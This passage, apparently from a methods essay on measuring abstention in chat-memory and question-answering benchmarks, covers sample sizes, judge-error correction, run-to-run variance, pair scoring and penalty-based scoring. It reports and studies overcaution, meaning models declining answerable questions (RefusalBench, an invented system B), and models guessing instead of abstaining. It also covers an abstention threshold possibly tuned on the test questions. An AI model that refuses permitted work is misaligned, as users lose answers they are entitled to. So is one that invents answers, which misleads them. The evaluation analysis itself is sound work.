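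If both systems answer the same questions, V is smaller because they tend to miss the same ones. V is lowest, at 0.09, when the better system declines every question the weaker one declines. About 71 questions are then enough, or closer to 80 with McNemar's exact test. A benchmark meant to separate good systems from very good ones therefore needs roughly 70 to 160 false-premise questions, depending on how much the systems' misses overlap.

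With only 30 questions, the same formula requires a gap of about 21 points even in the most favourable case, which is more than the 17 points between 83% and a perfect score. LongMemEval's abstention questions can distinguish a system that usually declines from one that rarely does, but they can't reliably rank systems that all score above 80%.

LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions give a Wilson interval only about four points wide for a score of 95.1%. That interval may be too narrow, because the questions concern just ten conversations, and a system that stores one conversation badly may get many of its questions wrong together. Miller measured this effect on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for it made the standard error 1.1 times as large on RACE-H and about three times as large on DROP. If the increase were as large for LoCoMo as for DROP, its 446 questions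 would be only as informative as about 48 independent ones. LongMemEval largely avoids this problem because each question has its own chat history.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations take the judge's 25 passes as correct, although the judge sometimes disagrees with human experts. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: failing a response that does abstain, and passing one that doesn't. The share of true abstentions that it correctly passes is its sensitivity, and the share of other responses that it correctly fails is its specificity. If the true abstention rate is θ, the judge will on average report a rate of

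p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for θ. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = ( p + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

The table applies it to 25 passes out of 30. The error rates are illustrative, because nobody has published the sensitivity and specificity of LongMemEval's judge on abstention questions.

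| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Equivalent count out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 25.0 |
| 93% | 93% | 88.8% | 26.6 |
| 90% | 100% | 92.6% | 27.8 |
| 100% | 80% | 79.2% | 23.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 20.0 |

The last row assumes that 20 of the 30 responses truly abstain. The judge counts all 20 as declined, along with half of the other ten, for a total of 25.

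If the judge wrongly fails true abstentions at the same rate as it wrongly passes misses, the correction raises a score of 25 out of 30, because there are many more true abstentions than misses. Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected score is too high when the true abstention rate is low. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of weak systems most, while a strict judge mainly lowers those of strong systems.

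The correction needs good estimates of the judge's error rates, which are hard to get for a small category. Suppose experts check 60 responses, of which 50 truly abstain and 10 don't, and the judge is right about 47 of the 50 and 9 of the 10. These figures are invented, but the total of 56 correct verdicts matches the agreement Wu and colleagues reported for abstention. The corrected rate is then 87%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for uncertainty about both the judge and the questions, runs from about 62% to 100%. The correction raises the estimate by four points and widens the interval by about 12.

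The correction can also produce impossible results. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 93%, a system that passes all 30 questions gets a corrected rate of 108%. Such a judge should wrongly fail about two of 30 perfect responses, so either it failed none by chance or its error rates are different for this system's responses. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of how well language models perform as judges, the correction pushed 30 of 35 scores above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist. Three of its four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled examples.

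The same problem can arise with an abstention category. If a system declines 25 of 30 questions, a check of all its responses leaves only five for estimating the judge's specificity. Evaluators can add more non-abstaining responses to the check, because the correction uses the judge's error rate within each group and doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. The added responses should resemble the system's real mistakes. A poor judge causes a separate problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small.

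If the judge has the same error rates for every system, the correction can't change their order, because it stretches all the scores by the same formula. But a judge may well have more trouble with one system's style than another's, for example if one adds related facts to its abstentions and the other gives a bare "I don't know". Mistakes can also cancel out in the total. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got 24 verdicts wrong, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the overall rate by only four points. Mistakes that cancel out this way can still distort a comparison made with McNemar's test, because it uses individual verdicts.

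For 30 responses, the best remedy is for two people to read them all and settle any disagreements, which would probably take less than an hour. The correction is then unnecessary. It is more useful for larger sets, such as LoCoMo's 446 questions or AbstentionBench's tens of thousands.

### Running the test again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same system may decline a question in one run and answer it in the next. Developers of chat-memory systems often report a single run. ContextStream, a memory service, reports a score of 484 out of 500 on LongMemEval from one run, with a Wilson interval of 94.9% to 98.0%. CortexDB, another memory system, also describes its benchmark results as single-attempt runs.

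Variation between runs is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the questions. A system that always declines the same 25 questions and answers the other five scores 25 of 30 on every run. If another system has an 83.3% chance of declining each question, its score varies from run to run, nearly always between 21 and 29. Nobody could tell the two apart after one run in which both scored 25.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation with a standard result:

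total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on the same question

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the total variance per question is p(1 − p), which is 0.139 for a rate of 83.3%. All of it is between questions in the first imaginary system and between runs in the second. Both systems have a standard error of 6.8 percentage points after a single run, which the Wilson interval already reflects.

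Averaging ten runs would reduce the second system's standard error from 6.8 points to 2.2, but it would not change the first system's, because every run repeats the same 30 results. The first system could still do much better or worse on 30 new questions, so ten identical scores of 25 would not establish its rate precisely. Wang criticises published benchmark results in which the spread between runs is the only measure of uncertainty.

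Real systems fall somewhere in between. On the mathematics and coding benchmarks that Wang studied, success rates on individual questions are distributed so that the two parts of the variance are roughly equal. If this also held for abstention, unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error at 83.3% from 6.8 points to 4.8, and only more questions could reduce it further. But Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so abstention may behave differently.

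Rerunning a test helps most when comparing models. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing their results question by question removes much of the variation between questions. Most of what remains is usually variation between runs, which averaging over reruns reduces. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't pair the results by question. With pairing and averaging over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough.

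Evaluators who repeat a test should keep the verdict for each question in each run. If a model declines 250 times in ten runs of 30 questions, treating the results as 300 separate questions gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 87%. That is far too narrow, because the same 30 questions appear ten times. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 30 averages.

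Miller also advises against making the model less random just to get steadier scores. A system that declines a question 70% of the time at its normal setting might decline it every time at the least random setting. The scores would then vary less between runs but would no longer describe the system people use.

Some differences between runs are too large for chance to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.1% in one run on LoCoMo's adversarial questions and 83.4% in another. Those scores are more than five standard errors apart, even if each verdict varies independently from run to run.

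### What the category contributes to the total

Each of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions is worth 0.2 percentage points of the overall score. A system that declines 25 of them loses 1.0 point, and one that declines none loses 6.0 points. The second system can still score 94.0% if it answers every other question correctly.

In a more realistic comparison, two systems both score 90.0%. One answers 420 of the 470 ordinary questions correctly and declines all 30 abstention questions, while the other answers 450 correctly and declines none of the 30. The second would give an unsupported answer every time a user asked about something that never came up, but the headline score doesn't show this difference.

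Even a total as high as ContextStream's 484 of 500 leaves the abstention rate uncertain. If none of the 16 misses were on abstention questions, the rate would be 100%, and if all of them were, it would be 14 of 30, or 47%. The interval around the total is only about three points wide, but it doesn't narrow this range because it applies to the average over all 500 questions.

The total can also hide a large change in the category. Suppose an update reduces a system's abstentions from 25 to 15 of 30 and changes nothing else, so its total falls from 90.0% to 88.0%. From the totals alone, a reader can't distinguish this drop from chance (p of about 0.3). The drop within the category is significant even under Fisher's exact test, which is conservative (p of about 0.013). Thirty questions are too few to rank good systems precisely, but they are enough to detect a large failure if someone reports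 the category separately.

How much abstention affects the headline score depends on the benchmark and on how the evaluator averages. If LongMemEval's headline score were the plain average of its five abilities, failing every abstention question would lower the score by 20 points instead of 6. On LoCoMo, a system that failed every adversarial question could score at most 77.5% across all 1,986 questions.

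## Why the rate needs a matching test on answerable questions

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 30 of 30 on LongMemEval's abstention questions but fails all 470 answerable ones. The abstention rate doesn't show that failure, so an evaluator also has to count how often the system declines questions that have an answer.

A high abstention rate may come from general caution rather than from recognising which questions have no answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline when the text they are given is flawed. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones. Across the models tested, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to decline more answerable ones.

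### The two-by-two table

Every response falls into one of four cells:

| | System abstains | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | Correct abstention (a) | Missed abstention (b) |
| Answerable question | Wrong abstention (c) | Attempted answer (d) |

Four measures come from these counts:

- Abstention recall, a / (a + b), is the abstention rate.
- Abstention precision, a / (a + c), is the share of the system's abstentions that were correct.
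- The over-abstention rate, c / (c + d), is the share of answerable questions that the system declined.
- F1, 2a / (2a + b + c), is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

Suppose we give two systems, A and B, all 500 LongMemEval questions. A declines 25 of the 30 unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 10 answerable ones. B declines 29 of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 60 answerable ones.

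| System | Correct abstentions (of 30) | Wrong abstentions (of 470) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 2.1% |
| B | 29 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 12.8% |
| Always abstains | 30 | 470 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 100% |

B has the better abstention rate and avoids four more unsupported answers than A, but it also declines 50 more questions that it could have tried to answer. When B responds that it has no record of something, that response is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

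A standard LongMemEval run doesn't count wrong abstentions, because the judge for ordinary questions marks both "I don't know" and an invented answer as incorrect. The run already produces the 470 responses to those questions, so the evaluator only needs to pass them to a judge like AbstentionBench's to get the count.

### Precision depends on the mix of questions

Only 6% of LongMemEval's questions are unanswerable, so even a small over-abstention rate produces many wrong abstentions compared with the 30 possible correct ones. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, then

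precision = u × recall / ( u × recall + (1 − u) × over-abstention rate )

The next table keeps each system's recall and over-abstention rate fixed and changes only the mix.

| Share unanswerable | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 6% (LongMemEval) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 22% (LoCoMo) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

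B's precision ranges from 0.07 to 0.88 although its behaviour never changes. The F1 ranking also depends on the mix of questions, with B overtaking A once more than about 39% are unanswerable. Precision and F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a developer can learn little from them about users who ask a different mix of questions. The developer can work out precision for any mix from recall and the over-abstention rate.

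It also helps to compare F1 with the score of a system that always abstains. In RefusalBench's short-answer test, about two-thirds of the 1,600 questions call for a refusal, so refusing everything would give an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's error rates imply an F1 of at most about 0.85, only about 0.05 above that.

*PeerQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific papers, shows the same problem with fewer unanswerable questions (112) than answerable ones (383). In one setting, a small Llama 3 model abstained on 88% of the unanswerable questions but also on 75% of the answerable ones. Its precision was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for always abstaining. In another setting, the model abstained on only 44% of the answerable questions, yet its F1 for unanswerable questions was lower (0.37, compared with 0.40).

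The over-abstention rate depends on which answerable questions the evaluator uses, though not on the share of answerable questions in the test. Muhamed and colleagues' answerable questions contain slight flaws that shouldn't stop a competent model from answering, so GPT-4o would probably decline ordinary questions less often. In a memory test, the rate also rises when the system fails to find the relevant chat. The system is then being honest when it says "I have no record of that", and this answer is better for the user than a guess.

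The table also doesn't show whether attempted answers are right. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol each rejected 19 of 20 impossible beam designs. On 38 valid problems about beams and spinning disks, Sol wrongly flagged none as impossible, while Luna wrongly flagged 18. Luna solved only six and neither flagged nor solved the other 14. Its over-abstention rate of 47% therefore understates how badly it did on the valid problems. Evaluators should also report accuracy on answerable questions, whether or not they use a score that penalises wrong answers.

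### Scoring questions in matched pairs

The two rates come from different questions, so a system may decline the abstention questions because of their subject or wording. Matched pairs reduce this problem. The evaluator pairs each altered question with its original and gives credit only if the system answers the original correctly and abstains on the altered version. For example, the system has to recall the lemon blueberry cake for the niece's party and decline to name one for the uncle's.

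A system that always abstains or always answers gets no pairs right. Even a system that knows every answer but abstains at random with probability q gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%.

An evaluator can't work out the pair score from the two separate totals. If a system answers 26 of the 30 originals and declines 25 of the 30 twins, it could have anywhere from 21 to 25 pairs right. The evaluator also needs to know which questions the system got right.

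*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a more general version of this idea, "contrast consistency", as being right on every member of a set of closely related examples. This standard can be hard to meet. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), which uses pairs to test whether models pick the currently valid value from a dialogue, Qwen-7B was right on 43.4% of individual items but on both members of only 2.7% of pairs. Randomly distributed successes would have given about 19%, which suggests that the model often gave the same answer to both members.

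Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied pair scoring to abstention in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, calling it "dual accuracy". They took multiple-choice questions about images and made an unsolvable version of each by removing the correct option, substituting unrelated options or changing the image. On the pairs made by removing the correct option, GPT-4V, now an old model, answered 80.0% of the standard questions correctly but got both versions right in only 49.0% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.4% on the standard questions and 0.6% on pairs. The standard scores come from a prompt designed to maximise them, so part of each gap may be due to the prompt.

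Pair scores can also show when a higher abstention rate is no real improvement. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, a small model that reads images, on Miyai and colleagues' benchmark. On questions paired with the wrong image, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient raised correct abstentions from 78.1% to 97.1%. But accuracy on the standard questions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%, and dual accuracy, the pair score, fell from 53.4% to 52.3%. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal activity, raised abstention only to 84.6% but improved dual accuracy to 57.6%.

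These figures are not quite consistent. A model that gets 63.0% of the standard questions and 97.1% of their twins right must get both questions right in at least 60.1% of the pairs, but the reported dual accuracy is 52.3%. The dual accuracy presumably follows a stricter rule or covers a different set of questions. The comparison with and without the instruction is still informative if both results follow the same rule.

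#### Pairing LongMemEval's questions

LongMemEval suits this method because Wu and colleagues built its abstention questions from questions of the other types. The benchmark includes both the niece question and the uncle question. An evaluator should check that each of the other altered questions also has its original among the 470, and restore any that are missing. Asking both questions in a pair about the same chat history would be better still. The uncle question's history would work for both because it still contains the niece's cake.

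The abstention rate also gives credit to systems that abstain only because they failed to store information. A system that never stored the niece's cake will say it has no record of either party. It gets full marks on the uncle question because it lacks the one fact that could have misled it. Pair scoring gives it no credit, since it fails the matching question about the niece.

Yang and Wang also call their valid and impossible problems "twins", but they generated the two groups independently, so those problems can't be scored this way. Where true pairs exist, the evaluator should still report accuracy on the originals, because a system with poor memory can't get many pairs right, however well it recognises a false premise. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore propose comparing a model's consistency with what equally accurate models could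 achieve. A score from 30 pairs is also as statistically uncertain as a score from any other 30 results.

### Graphonomous's threshold

One memory system's results show why these checks matter. Graphonomous' *LongMemEval Benchmark* reports that the system declined 21 of the 30 abstention questions in version 0.3.2 and 29 in version 0.3.3. Its developers headed this result "Abstention solved".

Graphonomous finds stored material but doesn't write answers. A small model turns the question and each stored passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A quick search then finds the passages closest to the question and gives each a similarity score. A second model, the reranker, analyzes the best candidates in more detail and reorders them.

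The old version abstained if the score gap was below 0.05 or the mean score was below 0.25. The developers found that the reranker raised the scores of irrelevant passages when there was no match. The new version therefore checks the top similarity scores before reranking, using their mean, their spread and how quickly they fall, and abstains if they are low and flat.

This is a sensible way to detect a subject that never came up. It is less suited to altered questions, because a question about baking for an uncle's party closely matches the niece's cake. The original question would probably score similarly, so a threshold strict enough to reject the altered question might also reject the original.

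#### What it cost on answerable questions

The developers don't report how many of the 470 answerable questions fell below the threshold. The new version gained eight correct abstentions. If it also declined more than eight answerable questions (1.7% of the 470) that the old version got right, the change made the system worse on the benchmark as a whole.

The overall score of 92.6% measures retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the system wrongly abstains on answerable questions. Its largest part, 35%, depends on whether the system found the right chat session, and the rest on related measures such as matching keywords. For the 30 abstention questions, the developers report 29 correct abstentions and a session hit rate of 86.7%, or 26 questions. The system therefore both abstained and got credit for finding a session on at least 25 questions. If the scoring treats answerable questions the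 same way, a wrong abstention wouldn't lower the score.

#### Whether it was fitted to the test

The developers call the threshold "learned" but don't name any data they used to learn it other than the benchmark. If they chose it by looking at the same 30 questions, the score of 29 out of 30 shows how well the threshold fits those questions, not how well it would work on new ones. The improvement is statistically significant (p is about 0.02 or lower on a paired test), but the test can't rule out this problem because it assumes that nobody adjusted the system to the questions. The release also changed how the system indexes facts and ranks sessions, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

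Hasanov and colleagues handled this better by choosing the thresholds for the methods they compared on separate validation questions and keeping them fixed for the test. When a benchmark had no validation questions, they used another dataset. Graphonomous's developers could do something similar by altering about a hundred of LongMemEval's other questions as Wu and colleagues did. They could set the threshold on the resulting pairs of original and altered questions, then report results for both questions in each of the 30 official pairs.

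### Why AbstentionBench reports mainly recall

Kirichenko and colleagues calculate recall, precision and F1 for AbstentionBench. They focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, and F1 ranked the models in mostly the same order as recall. This is reasonable for their main comparison, which covers general-purpose models that nobody had tuned to do well on the benchmark. The models' usual fault was answering too readily, so recall captured most of the differences between them.

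High precision is less reassuring on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions. On an evenly split dataset, a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.95 imply an over-abstention rate of about 4%. The same recall and over-abstention rate would give a precision of only 0.55 on LongMemEval, where a smaller share of the questions is unanswerable.

Recall alone is an unreliable measure once someone trains, prompts or adjusts a system to abstain more. Pan and colleagues, who use F1 as their main measure on AbstentionBench, tested several versions of Qwen3-8B trained with abstention in mind. On a small dataset of known and unknown facts, four versions reached 100% recall with precision between 66% and 74%. Recall can't distinguish these four from each other or from a program that always abstains.

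Some of those wrong abstentions may be correct answers with caveats. The published percentages fit a dataset of 23 unanswerable and 23 answerable questions, so the version with 66% precision would have abstained on 12 answerable ones, yet it scored 100% for accuracy. Probably one judge marked the answers correct while the other counted their caveats as abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues' abstention judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample, and 14% of the responses it labelled abstentions were not. Anyone measuring over-abstention should therefore read a sample of the supposed wrong abstentions.

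The effect of a prompt is also hard to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging abstention raised recall without much loss of precision. When Hasanov and colleagues tested a similar instruction on another set of image questions, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but correct answers fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

Even models without special training can have precision well below 1 on false-premise questions. Pan and colleagues report 74.4% for GPT-5.2, 83.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87.8% for Gemini 3 on one dataset. The percentages fit 54 false-premise questions and 46 ordinary ones, which would put the over-abstention rates at about 24%, 13% and 11%. GPT-5.2 has higher recall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.3% to 55.6%) but a slightly lower F1 (66.0 to 66.7), so which model ranks higher depends on the measure.

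## Scores that combine right answers, errors and abstentions

Recall and the over-abstention rate don't measure whether attempted answers are right, and accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. To combine all three outcomes in one figure, an evaluator has to decide how many points an abstention is worth relative to right and wrong answers, and that choice determines when guessing raises a system's score.

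### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On an answerable question, accuracy awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a system's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score (the average over many such questions) is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a correct answer scores 1 and both errors and abstentions score 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has a chance of being right. Guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

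Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any grader that awards only 0 or 1 and gives 0 for abstaining. One of the possible answers must be right, so whatever the system believes, at least one answer has a positive probability of scoring the point. The proof assumes that every question has a right answer other than abstaining, so it doesn't cover LongMemEval's question about the uncle's party, where abstaining scores the point.

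### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose instead that a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is now

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If we call that value t, the confidence threshold, and solve for L, the penalty is

L = t/(1 − t)

An evaluator who wants systems to answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error. A system that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain. At 90% it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. With a threshold of 0, the score is plain accuracy. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper misprints the penalty for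 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

For example, suppose a system faces 100 questions. Its best answer is 95% likely to be right on 60 of them and 30% likely to be right on the other 40. The table shows its expected results if it answers every question and if it abstains on those 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
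| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69% | −24 |
| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | 48 |

Accuracy favours answering everything by 12 points, and the penalty score favours abstaining by 72.

An evaluator can create the same incentives by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to the version with penalties. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern recognition, and school examiners have long used similar penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT.

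### The case against accuracy as the main score

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this reasoning to explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

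Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But developers choose between models using benchmarks that give no credit for that answer, so models are always in "test-taking" mode, as Kalai and colleagues put it. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

To support this, they examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. The instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented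 answer.

The sample is small, at ten benchmarks, and dates from June 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's follow-up in *Nature*, gives a clear example of the effect. The team tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net points per 100 at t = 0.5 | Right when told always to guess |
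|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | 20.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher at any threshold above about 8%. It is also slightly more accurate when both models are told to guess, so its accuracy in the ordinary test was lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

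The example shows that accuracy can rank models badly. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination, because OpenAI released a model that abstained on 63% of the questions while most leaderboards still used accuracy. Developers can evidently train for abstention despite the incentive to guess, though their models may rank lower as a result.

### Stating the threshold in the question

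Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, with wording such as "Answer only if you are > t confident" followed by the penalty. If the threshold is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether cautious or bold models score better, and developers can reasonably complain about an unannounced rule. A stated threshold lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to adopt the change because developers already follow those scores.

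The *Nature* paper tests whether this would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. It uses a simple method of reducing them, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The team applied this method to four models that were at the frontier at the time. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
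|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raises every model's score whether or not the question states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule also makes the models abstain more appropriately without any extra method. For instance, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18.

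#### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The most serious objection is that many models don't adjust to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on answerable questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

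Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The models were responding to the wording of the reply format, but anyone who saw only the 91% abstention rate might have concluded that they were obeying the threshold.

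Larger models do somewhat better. All four in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure. As the stated penalty grew, the models expressed about the same confidence and kept answering, so their scores fell well below zero on difficult benchmarks.

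*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an extra option for abstaining. It reports that a model's confidence affected whether it chose that option, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the question. A model can use its confidence this way and still fail to apply the cut-off given in the prompt.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a stated threshold to make a deployed system cautious. They don't undermine the penalty score as a measurement, since a model that answers too readily at t = 0.9 gets a low score, as it should. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers that fall below the threshold. Moon tried this, and it worked well at t = 0.5 when the estimates had been adjusted on the same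 kind of question. When the estimates were adjusted on one trivia dataset and used on another, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than simply offering "I abstain" as an option.

#### Realism and the choice of penalty

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely attach a scoring rule to their questions. Including one in a test also shows the system that it can abstain, as forced choice does. Evaluators can address this by running the questions with and without the rule and applying the penalty to both sets of results.

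The right penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to set. An invented figure for an elevator's capacity could kill someone, while an invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm. No single penalty suits both, but evaluators who publish the numbers of right, wrong and abstaining responses let readers apply their own. These three categories are a simplification, since a reply such as "sometime in autumn" to a question about a birthday is useful but is neither a full answer nor an abstention.

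### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) grade each response to the SimpleQA benchmark as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. But developers have often announced SimpleQA results as plain accuracy.

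*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned SimpleQA, cut it to 1,000 questions and reported F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. On average, a guess lowers F1 only if its chance of being right is less than half the current F1. A model that scores 55.6, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, therefore gains by answering whenever it is more than about 28% sure.

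AA-Omniscience uses an explicit penalty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced it with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has two main measures besides accuracy:

- The index, now called the net score, is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points.
- The hallucination rate is wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted). It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct.

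The net score is the penalty rule with L = 1, so it rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of the model's answers that are false. In its original results, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 39% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions (0.81 × 61%) and Grok 4 to about 39%, which puts their net scores near −10 and 0. Only three models had net scores above zero.

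Models have since improved a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which omits questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8%, which shows that a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

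The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, was right on 79% of the questions and had a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). When it didn't give the right answer, it apparently gave a wrong one more often than it abstained. At a penalty of 1, these errors took only about 12 points off its score. The same responses would score 43 at t = 0.75 and −29 at t = 0.9, which is below the score of a system that abstained on everything. A model told about the larger penalty might abstain more.

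#### When learning an answer raises the hallucination rate

Another problem with the hallucination rate is that it can rise when a model learns more, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and abstains on 270. Its hallucination rate is 360/630, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on, its rate rises to 360/600, or 60%, although it makes no new errors.

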